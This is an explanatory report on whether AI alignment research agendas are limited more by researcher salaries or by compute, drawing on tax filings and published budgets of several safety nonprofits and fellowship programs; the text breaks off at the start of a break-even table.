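# Researcher Labor and Compute as Costs in AI Alignment Research

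## What makes an agenda labor-bound or compute-bound?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems do what the people who build and use them intend. A common definition also covers a system's goals and values. Scientists do not yet understand what goals, if any, today's models have. So, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), by scientists from several countries, much current work relies on the narrower definition of "ensuring that AI behaves as intended."

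Money in alignment research goes mainly to researchers' salaries and computing power ("compute") for their experiments. How a budget divides between them depends on the agenda, meaning a line of research with its own problem and method. Proving theorems about AI systems requires little beyond a researcher's salary, while retraining language models also requires processors, sometimes a large number of them.

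An agenda is labor-bound if an extra dollar spent on researcher time would advance it more than an extra dollar spent on compute, and compute-bound if the reverse is true. Budgets and tax filings record past spending, so the larger of the two costs isn't necessarily the one where more money would help most.

### Four kinds of work

Theory produces formal models and proofs. One example is "Prover-Estimator Debate" by Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving, included in Arb Research's annual survey of the field, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. In a debate, two AI systems argue before a judge who may know less than either of them. The theorist designs rules under which honest argument wins, and proves that it does.

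Conceptual work also proceeds by argument, but in prose and without theorems. Arb Research lists an example of this too, "An alignment safety case sketch based on debate" by Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and the paper outlines one for a system trained through debate.

Governance-adjacent technical work develops verification methods, evaluation standards, and measurements of AI trends to inform rules and agreements. Hardware-based monitoring, for example, is meant to let an outside party check what computations a set of chips is running, and for whom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment of AI risks and safeguards, cautions that such mechanisms cannot detect every kind of threat and that some require specialized hardware.

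Empirical work involves experiments on trained models. In unlearning research, a team trains a finished model further to suppress dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, then attacks the resulting model to see whether the knowledge comes back. It often can, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes current unlearning algorithms as sometimes fragile and prone to side effects on a model's other abilities. Each new method requires another training run, as do many of the attacks on it, so compute costs grow with the number of methods and attacks tested.

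These four labels describe what a project produces and are only a rough guide to what it costs. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of how growing compute affects the verification of agreements to restrain AI, is governance-adjacent work that needs little beyond researchers' time. Testing models for dangerous capabilities can serve the same regulators but needs much more compute. The entry *Evals* (2025) on the website of the *Shallow review* acknowledges that testers take few samples from a vast space of possible behavior, and more thorough testing means paying for more queries. Costs also vary within empirical work. The projects in the entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) use lightweight tools, such as probes that read information off a model's internal activity, and a probe costs far less to train than the model it reads.

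A theoretical agenda can be labor-bound at first and become compute-bound when its predictions are tested. For example, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists an open problem in its Alignment Project about whether a theory of training could predict how sensitive a model's weights (the numbers it learns) are to its training data. Deriving a prediction requires researcher labor, while checking it against real networks requires training runs. Research on debate has already moved from theory to experiments, since Arb Research lists experiments with debating models alongside the protocol and the safety case.

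### Counting labor and compute

A researcher's fully loaded labor cost is salary plus benefits, payroll tax, office, management and support. Two common figures for the gap between salary and full cost differ because they measure different things.

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a forum post last updated in January 2025, estimates that an employee costs about 30 percent more than their gross salary once payroll tax, health insurance and pension contributions are included. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), benefits make up 31.5 percent of total compensation for full-time workers in American private industry, or $17.03 an hour on top of $36.97 in wages, a markup of 46 percent. But those benefits include $4.40 an hour of paid leave, which an annual salary already covers. Counting paid leave as salary lowers the markup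 to just over 30 percent, in line with the forum post. The markup may be lower for well-paid researchers, because health insurance premiums do not rise in proportion to salary.

The same post gives a second rule of thumb, that an employee costs an organization about twice their gross salary. It is based on the tax returns of two nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where total expenses were 1.6 times wages, and Redwood Research, where they were 3.3 times wages. Because total expenses include compute, doubling salaries to estimate labor and then adding a compute bill counts some of the compute twice.

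Compute, in the plain description of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), consists of specialized chips and the data centers and electricity that run them. A research group can get it in several ways, and they show up differently in the accounts:

- Rented GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work) come with an hourly price and a clear invoice.
- Owned hardware costs a lot in one year and little afterwards, so a fair annual figure spreads the purchase over the machine's useful life and adds power and hosting. The engineer who keeps it running belongs under labor.
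- API calls are paid queries to a model on someone else's servers. They buy inference compute, the computing power that runs an already trained model, and providers usually bill by the token, a fragment of text.
- Agent tokens are also inference compute, but here the buyer is running an AI research agent, a system that carries out research tasks over many steps. The money counts as compute even where the agent does work that an assistant would otherwise do.
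- Free credits from a cloud provider or an AI company are in-kind compute. They cost the group nothing and may never enter its budget, though the experiments they pay for are as real as any others.

Safety teams inside AI companies often are not billed for compute. Their compute still has an opportunity cost because, as *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* says, compute used for safety cannot also serve customers or advance the frontier.

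The compute share of a budget is C/(C + W), where C is compute spending and W is fully loaded labor spending. Here is a year's budget for a hypothetical group of five that does unlearning experiments.

| Item | Cost |
|---|---|
| Five salaries of $150,000 | $750,000 |
| Benefits and payroll tax, 30 percent of salary | $225,000 |
| Office, management and support, $45,000 per researcher | $225,000 |
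| **Labor (W)** | **$1,200,000** |
| Eight rented GPUs, all year, at $2.50 an hour each | $175,000 |
| Workstations: $120,000 spread over four years, plus $10,000 a year for power | $40,000 |
| API calls | $35,000 |
| Agent tokens | $20,000 |
| Free credits, valued at market price | $30,000 |
| **Compute (C)** | **$300,000** |

The compute share is 300,000 / 1,500,000, or 20 percent, but it depends considerably on accounting choices. Counting only salaries instead of fully loaded labor costs raises it to 29 percent. Leaving out the free credits and charging the workstations to the year of purchase gives 23 percent in that year and 17 percent in each of the next three. The research is the same in every case, so a difference of five or ten points between two groups' published figures may reflect only how they did their accounting.

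### The larger cost, the scarcer input and the next dollar

People arguing about research budgets easily conflate three claims: that labor costs more, that labor is scarcer, and that the next dollar should go to labor. In *Brandon Riggs's quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, Riggs worried about the compute budgets he was hearing of and asked what kind of discovery would justify spending $50,000. Someone asked why he was looking at compute and not at salaries, given that his figures were low next to one safety researcher's annual pay. Riggs answered that compute spending at some budgets he had heard of could match a high annual salary within a month, or within days. The discussion had moved from value for money to which cost was larger. The reply had a point, since the larger item in a budget deserves at least as much scrutiny as the smaller one, but it does not help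 anyone decide whether the $50,000 experiment is worth running.

Which cost is larger is a matter of arithmetic. Labor is larger whenever the compute share is below one half.

An input is scarce when a group cannot readily get more of it at the going price. Unfilled posts and a waiting list for the cluster are signs of scarcity. Researchers often talk about labor and compute in these terms. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), compute came up as a limiting factor in 11 conversations, and one participant described human time as "a very key constraint on progress." The interviewees were discussing AI research in general, and these remarks don't show how much their groups spend on either input.

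A shortage of researchers doesn't always make hiring the best use of the next dollar. If only a few dozen people can do a certain kind of work and all of them have jobs, a bigger hiring budget will mostly raise their pay or move them from one group to another. The same money might achieve more as compute for the people already at work.

The value of the next dollar depends on what an addition would change, and additions tend to buy less than what came before them. The model in *Agreements Have a Clock* happens to include a clean example. Its calibration assumes that, at a given level of AI capability, quadrupling the compute in capability research only doubles the pace of progress. The first unit of compute yields as much as the next three together. That is an assumption about capability research, and an alignment group's returns could fall faster or slower. Still, wherever returns diminish,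 the average dollar a group has spent on an input is a poor guide to the next one. (A later section, on whether compute can replace researchers, treats this formally.)

The invented group can show how much the claims differ. Suppose each of its five researchers designs one experiment a month, and each experiment occupies all eight rented GPUs for ten days. The experiments need fifty days of machine time each month, but only thirty are available, so three finish and two join the queue. After three months, six experiments are waiting, and a new one would have to wait sixty days to start.

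Labor is 80 percent of this group's costs, but the group is compute-bound, so the next dollar should go to compute. If a donor paid for a sixth researcher, at $240,000 fully loaded, the group would design six experiments a month while its machines still finished three, and the backlog would grow faster. A second set of eight GPUs would cost $175,000 and raise capacity to six experiments a month, enough to run the five new ones and gradually clear the backlog. Labor would still be 72 percent of costs, but once the backlog was gone, the group would be labor-bound and a third set of GPUs would sit idle.

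The example assumes that the donor's money would hire a sixth researcher who only adds ideas, which would not help here. An engineer who cut each run from ten days to five would also clear the queue, and might be worth the extra $65,000 a year over the GPUs for other reasons. Someone good at judging which two of the five monthly experiments to drop might also help. Two of the participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* thought that the bottleneck in research ideation was sorting good ideas from bad ones, rather than having ideas. So although a long queue for the machines is good evidence of a problem, it is weaker evidence that the lab needs more machines.

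### What public records can show

The main public record for American nonprofits is Form 990, the annual return that most tax-exempt organizations with at least $200,000 in receipts or $500,000 in assets file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS's *Instructions for Form 990 Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax (2025)* (2025) put pay, pensions, other benefits and payroll tax on lines 5 to 10. Those lines are a fair measure of labor spending, although they combine researchers with other staff.

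IRS Form 990 has no separate line for compute. Line 14, for information technology, covers hardware, software and support services, but also website design and virus protection. Line 13, for office expenses, includes equipment rental, so a bookkeeper might enter rented GPUs there. Depreciation on owned machines goes on line 22, and part of the electricity bill may be included in occupancy on line 16.

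Donated compute can be missing entirely from the revenue a nonprofit reports to the IRS. The IRS does not let filers report donated services, or the donated use of equipment, as contributions. They do have to report donated property, according to the IRS page *Exempt organizations annual reporting requirements*. A nonprofit would therefore report a donated server as a contribution, but not a year's free use of the same server. Audited financial statements sometimes include what the filings omit, because accounting rules call for recording donated services in certain circumstances.

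Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, used the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, Minimax and Z.ai, to break their spending down into R&D compute, inference compute and staff. Its table does not list safety research separately.

All of these records measure spending, so the invented group's return would show the same large payroll and modest technology bill whether its experiments waited sixty days or none. If a sensible group could move its money freely, it would shift funds toward whichever input did more good until the last dollar did equally well in both, and its budget would reflect that judgment. But a grant that covers only salaries can't be spent on GPUs, however long the queue, and free compute credits can't be used to pay a researcher.

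## What do theory, conceptual and governance-adjacent groups spend their money on?

Theory, conceptual and governance-adjacent groups spend most of their money on people. The clearest accounts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit. For 2024, MIRI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* lists $4,306,304 in wages, $310,624 in benefits and $278,247 in payroll tax. Together these came to $4,895,175, or 75 percent of total expenses of $6,508,701. Benefits and payroll tax added only 14 percent to wages, less than half the 30 percent rule of thumb.

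### Governance and theory at MIRI

The other quarter is easier to follow in MIRI's *Financial Statements* (2025), the audit for the same year. Its expense total is $27,581 lower because it subtracts investment fees from investment income instead of listing them as an expense.

| Expense, 2024 | Whole organization | Research program |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $4,306,303 | $2,304,577 |
| Benefits and payroll tax | $588,872 | $294,278 |
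| Contract services | $738,565 | $481,920 |
| Rent and occupancy | $404,842 | $37,849 |
| Office expenses | $181,755 | $3,903 |
| Grants to others | $119,058 | $119,058 |
| Conferences, travel and meals | $74,436 | $7,768 |
| Depreciation, insurance and other | $67,289 | $0 |
| **Total** | **$6,481,120** | **$3,249,353** |

Like Form 990, the audit has no line for compute. Office expenses and depreciation totaled $214,087. If all of this had been spent on machines, the compute share, measured against employees' pay alone, would be about 4 percent. The true share is almost certainly lower, because those lines also cover supplies, furniture and fitting out an office, and the research program's part of office expenses was only $3,903.

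Contract services are a larger source of uncertainty. Counting that whole line as compute too would raise compute's share of spending to 16 percent, but at least some of it paid for labor. MIRI's tax return describes one contractor outside the United States who received $117,221 for bookkeeping, human resources and general support. If all contract spending were for labor, labor would be 87 percent of spending even before adding rent.

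MIRI doesn't seem to receive donated compute either. Its audit reports $224,584 of donated goods and services in 2023, all of it office space, and none in 2024.

However, these accounts belong to a governance and communications group that is only partly a theory group. The audit still describes MIRI's work as the study of "the mathematical underpinnings of intelligent behavior," but the tax return describes the research program as technical work that supports AI governance. MIRI's publications that year included a paper on ways to verify international agreements about AI development and two on what evaluations of AI systems can and can't establish. MIRI spent another $1,758,513 on outreach, nearly double the 2023 figure, while its research spending fell by more than a third.

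The spending data for theory come from earlier years, when MIRI's aim, according to its older page *Transparency and Financials*, was a theory of "extraordinarily reliable and robust AI agent designs." ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a newsroom database entry built from tax filings, lists 2017 wages of $1,165,585 out of $2,123,167 in total expenses, or 55 percent. Adding benefits and payroll tax at the 2024 rate of 14 percent brings the share to about 62 percent.

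MIRI spent a smaller share on its own employees when it did theory than when it did governance (on wages alone, 55 percent compared with 66). Spending on outside programs, rather than compute, may explain the difference. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a large funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years. The planned activities included a summer fellows program, workshops for computer scientists and internships. These programs involve paying for travel, rooms, meals and stipends, and most of that money falls outside the payroll although it buys researchers' time.

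MIRI's spending over time supports this reading. According to ProPublica, its yearly spending rose from $1.8 million in 2016 to $7.7 million in 2020, while wages stayed between 53 and 55 percent of the total each year. Spending on offices, visitors and events tends to grow with headcount, which would explain the steady share. Compute spending could also have grown at the same pace as wages, but only by coincidence.

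### Theory at the Alignment Research Center

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) does mathematical work on understanding what AI models have learned. Its accounts are harder to interpret because it also included a team that tested AI models. That team left to become METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), whose costs belong with empirical work. METR's costs were $8.2 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*.

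The 2023 return, republished on the nonprofit-filings site Siviq, covers both teams but lists theory separately at $938,180, or 18 percent of program spending. The money supported the existing researchers, two new hires, five visitors, a prize for a mathematical problem and "some proof of concept empirical experiments." Two people with the title of researcher, Jacob Hilton and Mark Xu, had combined base pay of $523,503. If both worked only on theory, their base pay made up 56 percent of theory spending.

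ARC spent $637,981 on information technology that year, about a tenth of its total spending. MIRI's entire office expenses in 2024 were under 3 percent of its total. Most of the difference probably comes from ARC's testing team, which had to run the models it tested. If the technology costs of ARC's programs were divided in proportion to each program's spending, theory's share would be about $111,000, or 12 percent of its budget. That is likely too high, because experiments were a minor part of the theory program's work.

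According to Siviq, ARC's audited statements include $709,495 of expenses that ARC did not report on Form 990. These were most likely donated services, which might have included free access to models or legal advice. They again cover both teams.

Labor can also be missing from the accounts. Intellispect's republished copy of ARC's 2022 filing lists Paul Christiano, the president, at 60 hours a week with no pay. Xu, listed at the same hours, earned $365,792. ARC spent about $1.4 million that year, so paying Christiano at Xu's rate would have raised its spending by roughly a quarter. In a small theory group, one unpaid founder can distort compute's share of spending as much as donated cloud credits would.

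The testing team was due to leave ARC in 2024, but that year's filing gives only a somewhat clearer picture because about half of the reported expenses were a single outgoing grant. Grantable, a database of grantmakers, lists total expenses of $9,054,183. Kindora, a similar database, lists the grant as $4,553,935 and dates it to 2025. The grant may well have gone to METR as part of the separation. Excluding it, ARC spent about $4.5 million.

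The seven paid people that Grantable names earned a total of $1,318,759, or 29 percent of that $4.5 million. This is not the full labor share, because the list covers only officers and the best-paid employees and leaves out benefits and contractors. One of the seven is a "member of technical staff," a title that appears beside the head of evaluations in the 2023 filing, so the $4.5 million may include some months of testing work. The $938,180 theory program of 2023 is smaller and older, but a better guide to what theory costs.

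### Conceptual work and measurement

Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how society might handle the arrival of AI systems far more capable than people. Its topics for 2026 include what character AI systems should have, how to prevent someone from using AI to stage a coup, and whether people could strike deals with AI systems to reduce the risk of a takeover. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) gives a baseline budget of $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time staff, or about $317,000 per staff member. The budget is divided into staff, program expenses and overhead, with no separate heading for compute.

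The $317,000 is the budget divided by all staff, including people who do no research, so it covers events, fellowships and overhead as well as salaries. It is still a reasonable measure of what one more person costs Forethought. The same page gives a larger budget of $5.1 million for 16.02 staff, in which the extra $1 million pays for 3.09 more people at about $324,000 each. (Both totals are rounded, so the true figure could be $30,000 higher or lower.) Costs rise almost exactly in line with headcount, as one would expect of a group that produces written arguments. Forethought told donors that more money would let it hire more researchers, including senior ones, and support others through fellowships and events.

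MIRI employed 28 people over the course of 2024, so it spent about $232,000 per employee. That count includes anyone who joined or left during the year, so the cost of a full-time position must have been higher, perhaps close to Forethought's.

Some of Forethought's ideas lead to experiments. For example, it plans to help others do technical research on "secret loyalties," cases where an AI system covertly serves one person or group. Finding these in trained models takes compute, but the teams running the experiments would pay for most of it. Conceptual work can therefore appear to need less compute than the research it starts.

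In governance-adjacent measurement work, one grant is labeled specifically for compute. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $600,000 grant from Coefficient Giving in July 2026, labeled "Compute budget," and a $22,732,096 grant for general support from the same funder in October 2026. The compute grant is 2.6 percent of the two combined.

That percentage is only a rough estimate of compute's share of Epoch's spending, because the list gives a date for each grant but no duration, and the two grants may cover different periods. If the $600,000 was for one year and the general support for two, the yearly share would be 5 percent. If the $600,000 was only meant to last the three months until the larger grant came, and Epoch kept spending at that rate, the share would be 17 percent. General support can also pay for compute, which would raise the share further. Epoch's earlier large grants from Coefficient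 Giving arrived in April of 2023, 2024 and 2025, so one year seems more plausible than three months or three years for most of its funding, but this is guesswork. Compute is not the larger cost under any of these readings.

Epoch needs some compute because part of its work is testing AI models. It helped create FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems for AI systems, and it lists model evaluations for Google DeepMind and xAI among its contracts. Other measurement work, such as tracking data centers, consists of finding and checking facts and needs little compute. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave $2,740,000 for a public data center tracker, more than four times the compute grant.

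### What a computer can settle

Compute is a small cost for these groups because few steps of their work depend on it. For example, the 2023 ARC prize was about matrix completion. A matrix is a grid of numbers, and the task is to fill in missing ones so that the whole grid has a required property, or to show that this is impossible.

A theorist working on this problem might spend the first half of a week reading the proof of a related result and finding the line where it fails for her problem. By Wednesday she has a procedure that seems to work, and she tests it on ten thousand random grids, which takes a few minutes on a laptop. A single failure would disprove the conjecture and save her a month of work, but even if the procedure succeeds on every grid, she still needs a proof, which more testing can't provide. She spends Thursday at a whiteboard with a colleague who doubts one of her assumptions,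 and Friday writing down what still holds.

Computers can also check proofs. A proof assistant is a program that verifies every step of an argument written in a formal language, and for most proofs an ordinary machine is enough. The expensive part is the mathematician's time spent translating the argument. (AI systems that do the translating, or find the proof themselves, turn some of that labor into inference compute, which a later section takes up.)

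Neither kind of run can show that the theorem is about the right thing. A proof about AI debate, for example, holds only for judges and debaters who satisfy its assumptions. Experiments can test whether real models do, but whether people should want the proof's definition of honesty has to be settled by further argument. Similarly, Forethought asks whether AI systems should follow instructions or virtues. Experimenters can train models both ways and compare their behavior, but someone still has to judge which behavior is better.

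Verification research is similarly divided. A researcher can work out at a desk what an inspector would need to know about a cluster of chips and which kinds of cheating a given mechanism would fail to detect, but showing that the mechanism works on real chips takes hardware and engineers.

Compute bills for this kind of work are therefore small. At $2.50 an hour, the price used for the invented group in the previous section, one GPU running day and night costs $21,900 a year. Added to Forethought's $317,000 per person, that would make compute 6 percent of the total, and the theorist with her ten thousand grids would leave the GPU idle nearly all the time. The first few hundred dollars of compute may be worth a great deal to her, since a counterexample can save weeks of trying to prove something false. After that, she runs out of questions that compute can help answer.

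### Would more theorists speed it up?

Compute may add little to theoretical work, and some alignment researchers argue that hiring more people may not help much either. The hardest parts have to happen one after another, so ten people can't do ten years of this work in one year. Nobody can prove theorems about a concept that hasn't been formulated yet, and a field must often work with a flawed concept for years before anyone understands it well enough to see what is wrong.

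The argument has a simple form. Suppose a problem needs *s* years of work that must happen in sequence, plus *p* person-years that people can share out. With *n* researchers it takes

T = s + p/n

years. Let *s* be 20 and *p* be 40. Four researchers need 30 years and eight need 25. Forty need 21, and no number of researchers can finish in less than 20.

The cost of each year saved rises steeply as more people are added. Four people working for 30 years is 120 person-years, and eight people working for 25 years is 200. At $317,000 per person-year, the larger group costs about $25 million more and saves five years, or about $5 million per year saved. Going from eight people to forty saves another four years, at about $51 million per year saved. These figures somewhat overstate the cost because they assume everyone is paid throughout, including the long stretches when only one person has anything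 to do, but the 20-year minimum does not depend on that assumption.

This problem mostly doesn't affect governance-adjacent measurement, because two analysts can track twice as many data centers as one without waiting for each other's ideas. Within alignment theory, it applies to finding a framework but not to working through the special cases of a known result, which is also easy to divide among researchers.

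The best reply is that several people attempting a step at once can speed it up, even if the steps must be done in order. The formula treats each step as a fixed amount of work, but finding a new concept is more like a search, in which nobody knows who will succeed or when. Suppose one researcher has a 10 percent chance each year of finding the missing idea, so the average wait is ten years. With five such researchers searching independently, the chance that at least one succeeds in a given year is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41 percent, and the average wait falls to about two and a half years. The total effort rises only from 10 person-years to about 12. On these assumptions, hiring more researchers greatly shortens the wait for little extra total effort.

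The speedup depends heavily on the researchers working independently. Five people who studied under the same supervisor and read the same posts may all overlook the same idea. In the extreme case, the five are no more likely to succeed than one would be, so the wait stays at ten years and the search uses 50 person-years instead of 10. Training time also limits the gain. If everyone needs three years to learn the existing theory before they can improve on it, one researcher takes 13 years on average and five take about five and a half, so the speedup drops from fourfold to a little over twofold.

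General relativity is a popular example of slow, solitary thought, and it gives some support to both sides of the question of whether more researchers speed up theory. Albert Einstein had the central physical idea in 1907 and the final equations in 1915, and eight people of his ability probably couldn't have done the same work in one year. But he was stuck on the mathematics until 1912, when his friend Marcel Grossmann shortened a sequential step by pointing him to the right geometry. By late 1915 the mathematician David Hilbert, who had different training, was close to the same equations through something like a second independent search.

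ARC's spending looks like a bet on this kind of search. Its prize for the matrix problem was $5,000, according to Kindora. An earlier contest offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for winning proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI model to report what it knows even when its training discourages it. ARC then held a week-long retreat for the winners, according to Intellispect. A prize reaches people outside the usual circle, who are less likely to share its blind spots, and it costs little if nobody succeeds. It suits a problem that an outsider can understand in a few weeks, since few people will spend three years learning a theory for a chance at $50,000.

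MIRI is the closest thing to a test of whether hiring speeds up this kind of research, but its history is not very informative. MIRI's spending more than quadrupled between 2016 and 2020, and by 2024 it had moved most of its effort to governance and outreach. That would be equally consistent with extra people being unable to speed up the central steps, with an approach that could not have worked at any staffing level, or with a change of mind about how much time was left.

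I think the reply is stronger than the argument when a newcomer can state and attack the problem quickly, but weaker when training is long and most of the field has had the same training.

Theory remains limited by labor more than compute, because another GPU would help a theorist who lacks an idea even less than another colleague would. Even so, spending more on researchers may not produce much progress.

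## What does empirical work cost per researcher, and when does compute overtake salary?

Compute can cost almost as much as pay for a researcher who runs experiments on AI models. The Anthropic Fellows Program has one of the few budgets that list both costs per person. Through the program, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, funds people from outside the company to spend four months on an empirical safety project with an Anthropic researcher as mentor. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, it offered each fellow $3,850 a week, or about $16,700 a month, plus about $15,000 a month for compute, which makes compute 47 percent of the two combined.

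### What a fellow costs

The first cohort, in March 2025, had a smaller stipend of $2,100 a week and a longer project of six months. Anthropic also budgeted about $10,000 per fellow per month for "compute, human data, and other research spending." Human data means answers, ratings or examples that paid workers produce, so it counts as labor. If all of the research money went to compute, compute made up 52 percent of the stipend and research budget combined. If a fifth of the research money paid for human data and the rest for compute, compute made up 42 percent.

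| | First cohort, 2025 | May and July cohorts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of project | 6 months | 4 months |
| Stipend per month | $9,100 | $16,700 |
| Research money per month | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| Stipend for the whole project | $54,600 | $66,700 |
| Research money for the whole project | $60,000 | $60,000 |

The monthly research budget rose by half, but the total per project is still $60,000 because a project now lasts only four months. The 2026 offer covers other research expenses separately, so the amount for compute alone has probably risen somewhat. The stipend rose by 83 percent per month and 22 percent per project. Anthropic still lists about $15,000 a month for compute for its next January cohort. More than 200 fellows have taken part since early 2025, and at $60,000 each, their research budgets would total about $12 million.

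An allowance is only a rough guide to spending. The first cohort shared a common pool, so a fellow with an expensive experiment could use what others left unspent, and someone testing prompts on a small model might need a tenth of the average. Fellows mainly use open models and public APIs, and some of the money may return to Anthropic through its own Claude API. Providing that access presumably costs the company less than it charges.

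The stipend also leaves out much of the labor cost. Fellows have access to benefits and a shared workspace, and the first cohort's offer included weekly meetings with mentors. The next table gives plausible costs for these. It uses the benefits markup and office costs of the invented group in the first section, and assumes that a mentor who costs $600,000 a year spends half a day a week on each fellow.

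| Monthly cost of one fellow | |
|---|---|
| Stipend | $16,700 |
| Benefits, 30 percent of stipend | $5,000 |
| Workspace and program staff | $3,750 |
| Mentor, a tenth of full time | $5,000 |
| **Labor (W)** | **$30,450** |
| **Compute (C)** | **$15,000** |
| **Compute share** | **33 percent** |

Compute is about a third of the cost of a fellow. Its share would be 30 percent if the mentor cost twice as much and 37 percent without a mentor.

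### Redwood's compute bill

Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, studies how to manage the risk of AI systems acting against human interests. Its accounts record actual spending rather than an allowance. Nonprofits must name their highest-paid contractors on Form 990, and three of the four that Redwood named for 2024 sell computing power or access to models. According to Siviq, Redwood paid $297,902 to DigitalOcean and $175,201 to Lambda for compute, and $150,018 to OpenAI for API access, a total of $623,121. Redwood spent $842,174 on employees' pay, benefits and payroll tax, so compute and API access made up 43 percent of the combined cost.

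The true compute share could be lower or higher. Redwood's other listed contractor was a research manager who received $105,000, and the group spent $337,323 on outside services of this general kind. Counting all of that as labor lowers the compute share to 35 percent. But a nonprofit only has to name contractors it paid more than $100,000, so a $90,000 bill from another AI company would not appear. Redwood spent $839,898 on office expenses and information technology, a lot for a group with six employees that spent only $7,932 on occupancy. Most of that $839,898 was probably compute, since rented equipment can go under office expenses. If all of it was, and only employees count as labor, the compute share was 50 percent.

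Cost per researcher is harder to estimate. Almost all of the wages went to three people, one of whom left in July, so the named compute bills come to about $240,000 per employee-year. But contractors must have used some of that compute. If they added the equivalent of two or three full-time researchers, the figure drops to between $110,000 and $140,000 per person. A fellow's allowance of $180,000 a year is between the two estimates.

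Measuring compute against Redwood's total expenses would have been much more misleading, because the total fell from $12,590,834 in 2023 to $2,922,498 in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*. The 2024 compute bill is 21 percent of that year's total but would have been 5 percent of 2023's.

Redwood's filings suggest two reasons for the fall. One is that Redwood stopped running Constellation, a Berkeley workspace that now hosts Anthropic's fellows. In 2024 it reported transferring the program to a separate nonprofit, along with a $250,000 grant and $429,955 of improvements to leased space. Redwood's "other assets" also fell by $5.5 million that year and its "other liabilities" by $3.7 million, which would fit the transfer of a long lease.

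The other reason is that Redwood employed fewer people. ProPublica lists four members of technical staff who left between June and November 2023. Wages fell from $3,320,863 to $742,219, although some of the difference was probably pay for Constellation's staff. With a 30 percent markup for benefits and payroll tax, the smaller payroll explains about $3.4 million of the $9.7 million fall.

That leaves $6.3 million, which must have gone to some mix of Constellation's running costs and research. If it had all gone to compute, it would have paid for nearly 290 GPUs running all year at $2.50 an hour each, far more than a small research team was likely to use. Most of it therefore probably went to running Constellation.

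This also weakens one of the first section's rules of thumb, based on Redwood's total expenses being 3.3 times its wages, because a high ratio can reflect spending on either compute or office space. The ratio was 2.5 in 2022 and 3.8 in 2023, when the total included a workspace for other organizations. In 2024 it was still 3.0, excluding the transfer to Constellation, but by then the main reasons were compute and contractors.

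### Free compute at METR and MATS

METR, the testing group that separated from ARC, spent about half its budget on wages in 2024 ($4,080,637 of $8,234,524, according to ProPublica). Six of METR's people also received a total of $457,601 that year from a related organization, most likely ARC before the separation. Including that money raises the wage share to 52 percent.

The other half had to cover more than any compute METR bought. Benefits and payroll tax would take $0.6 million to $1.2 million of it, with the low estimate based on MIRI's 14 percent markup and the high one on the 30 percent rule. The remaining $3 million or so also had to cover contractors, offices, travel and legal advice.

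Some of METR's contractors do the same tasks as the AI models it tests. METR uses their completion times to measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, timed on skilled people, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. According to METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025), most of the original tasks took contractors eight hours or less.

Suppose a contractor earns $100 an hour. One attempt at an eight-hour task costs $800, and three attempts at each of 100 such tasks cost $240,000. If an AI model uses a million tokens per attempt, at $10 per million, then ten attempts at each of the 100 tasks cost $10,000. On these assumptions, labor for a study of what AI models can do costs 24 times as much as compute.

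The cost of human labor also grows as models improve. METR reports that frontier models can already complete many of the original tasks, so measuring stronger models requires longer tasks. Timing one person on a forty-hour task would cost $4,000 at the same wage.

METR's accounts also leave out the compute it gets for free. METR says it has not accepted funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens" for evaluations, research and engineering. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, writes in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that several companies provide free access for research even when METR isn't evaluating a particular model.

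Free tokens could raise the compute share substantially. Adding 30 percent to METR's wages gives labor costs of about $5.3 million. If METR had also bought $500,000 of compute, its compute share would have been 9 percent. Adding $1 million of free tokens, valued at their normal price, would have raised the share to 22 percent. That valuation is high, because METR would probably run fewer experiments if it had to pay, and because serving the tokens costs an AI company less than it charges for them.

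Barnes lists free model access among METR's conflicting incentives, since the companies that provide it are the ones METR assesses. Paying for the same tokens would remove part of that conflict and raise compute's share of METR's spending, even if METR ran no more experiments. Free tokens may also be one reason she names hiring, rather than compute, as METR's central constraint.

MATS, which pairs trainee researchers in alignment, governance and security with mentors, publishes values for most of its donated compute. Its *Financial Transparency* lists $35,000 of Anthropic API credits in 2024, a $100,000 award from Google in 2025, and $120,000 of access to OpenAI's ChatGPT Pro and Codex in March 2026. It gives no value for 2025 research grants from the AI company Thinking Machines. The credits with published values were worth about half a percent of cash donations in both 2024 and 2025.

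None of the 2024 credits appear in MATS's tax return. Siviq lists its noncash contributions as zero, as one would expect from the IRS rule on donated services. MATS's audited statements don't fill the gap, because they also record no donated services and their total expenses match the return to the dollar. MATS reported only $10,350 for information technology that year, less than a third of the value of the missing credits. (It may have bought other compute under a $1,001,411 line called "program specific expenses.")

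Donated credits also restrict what researchers can do, because credits for a company's API usually can't pay for a rented GPU on which a trainee could read a model's internal activity or retrain it. A program that relies on donated credits may therefore do more API research than it would have chosen to do with cash.

### The break-even point

Suppose one researcher costs *L* dollars a year and one GPU costs *p* dollars an hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so compute costs as much as labor when the researcher uses

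G = L / (8,760 × p)

GPUs all year. Above that number, compute is the larger cost.

| Yearly cost of one researcher | $2 per GPU-hour | $2.50 | $3 | $4 |
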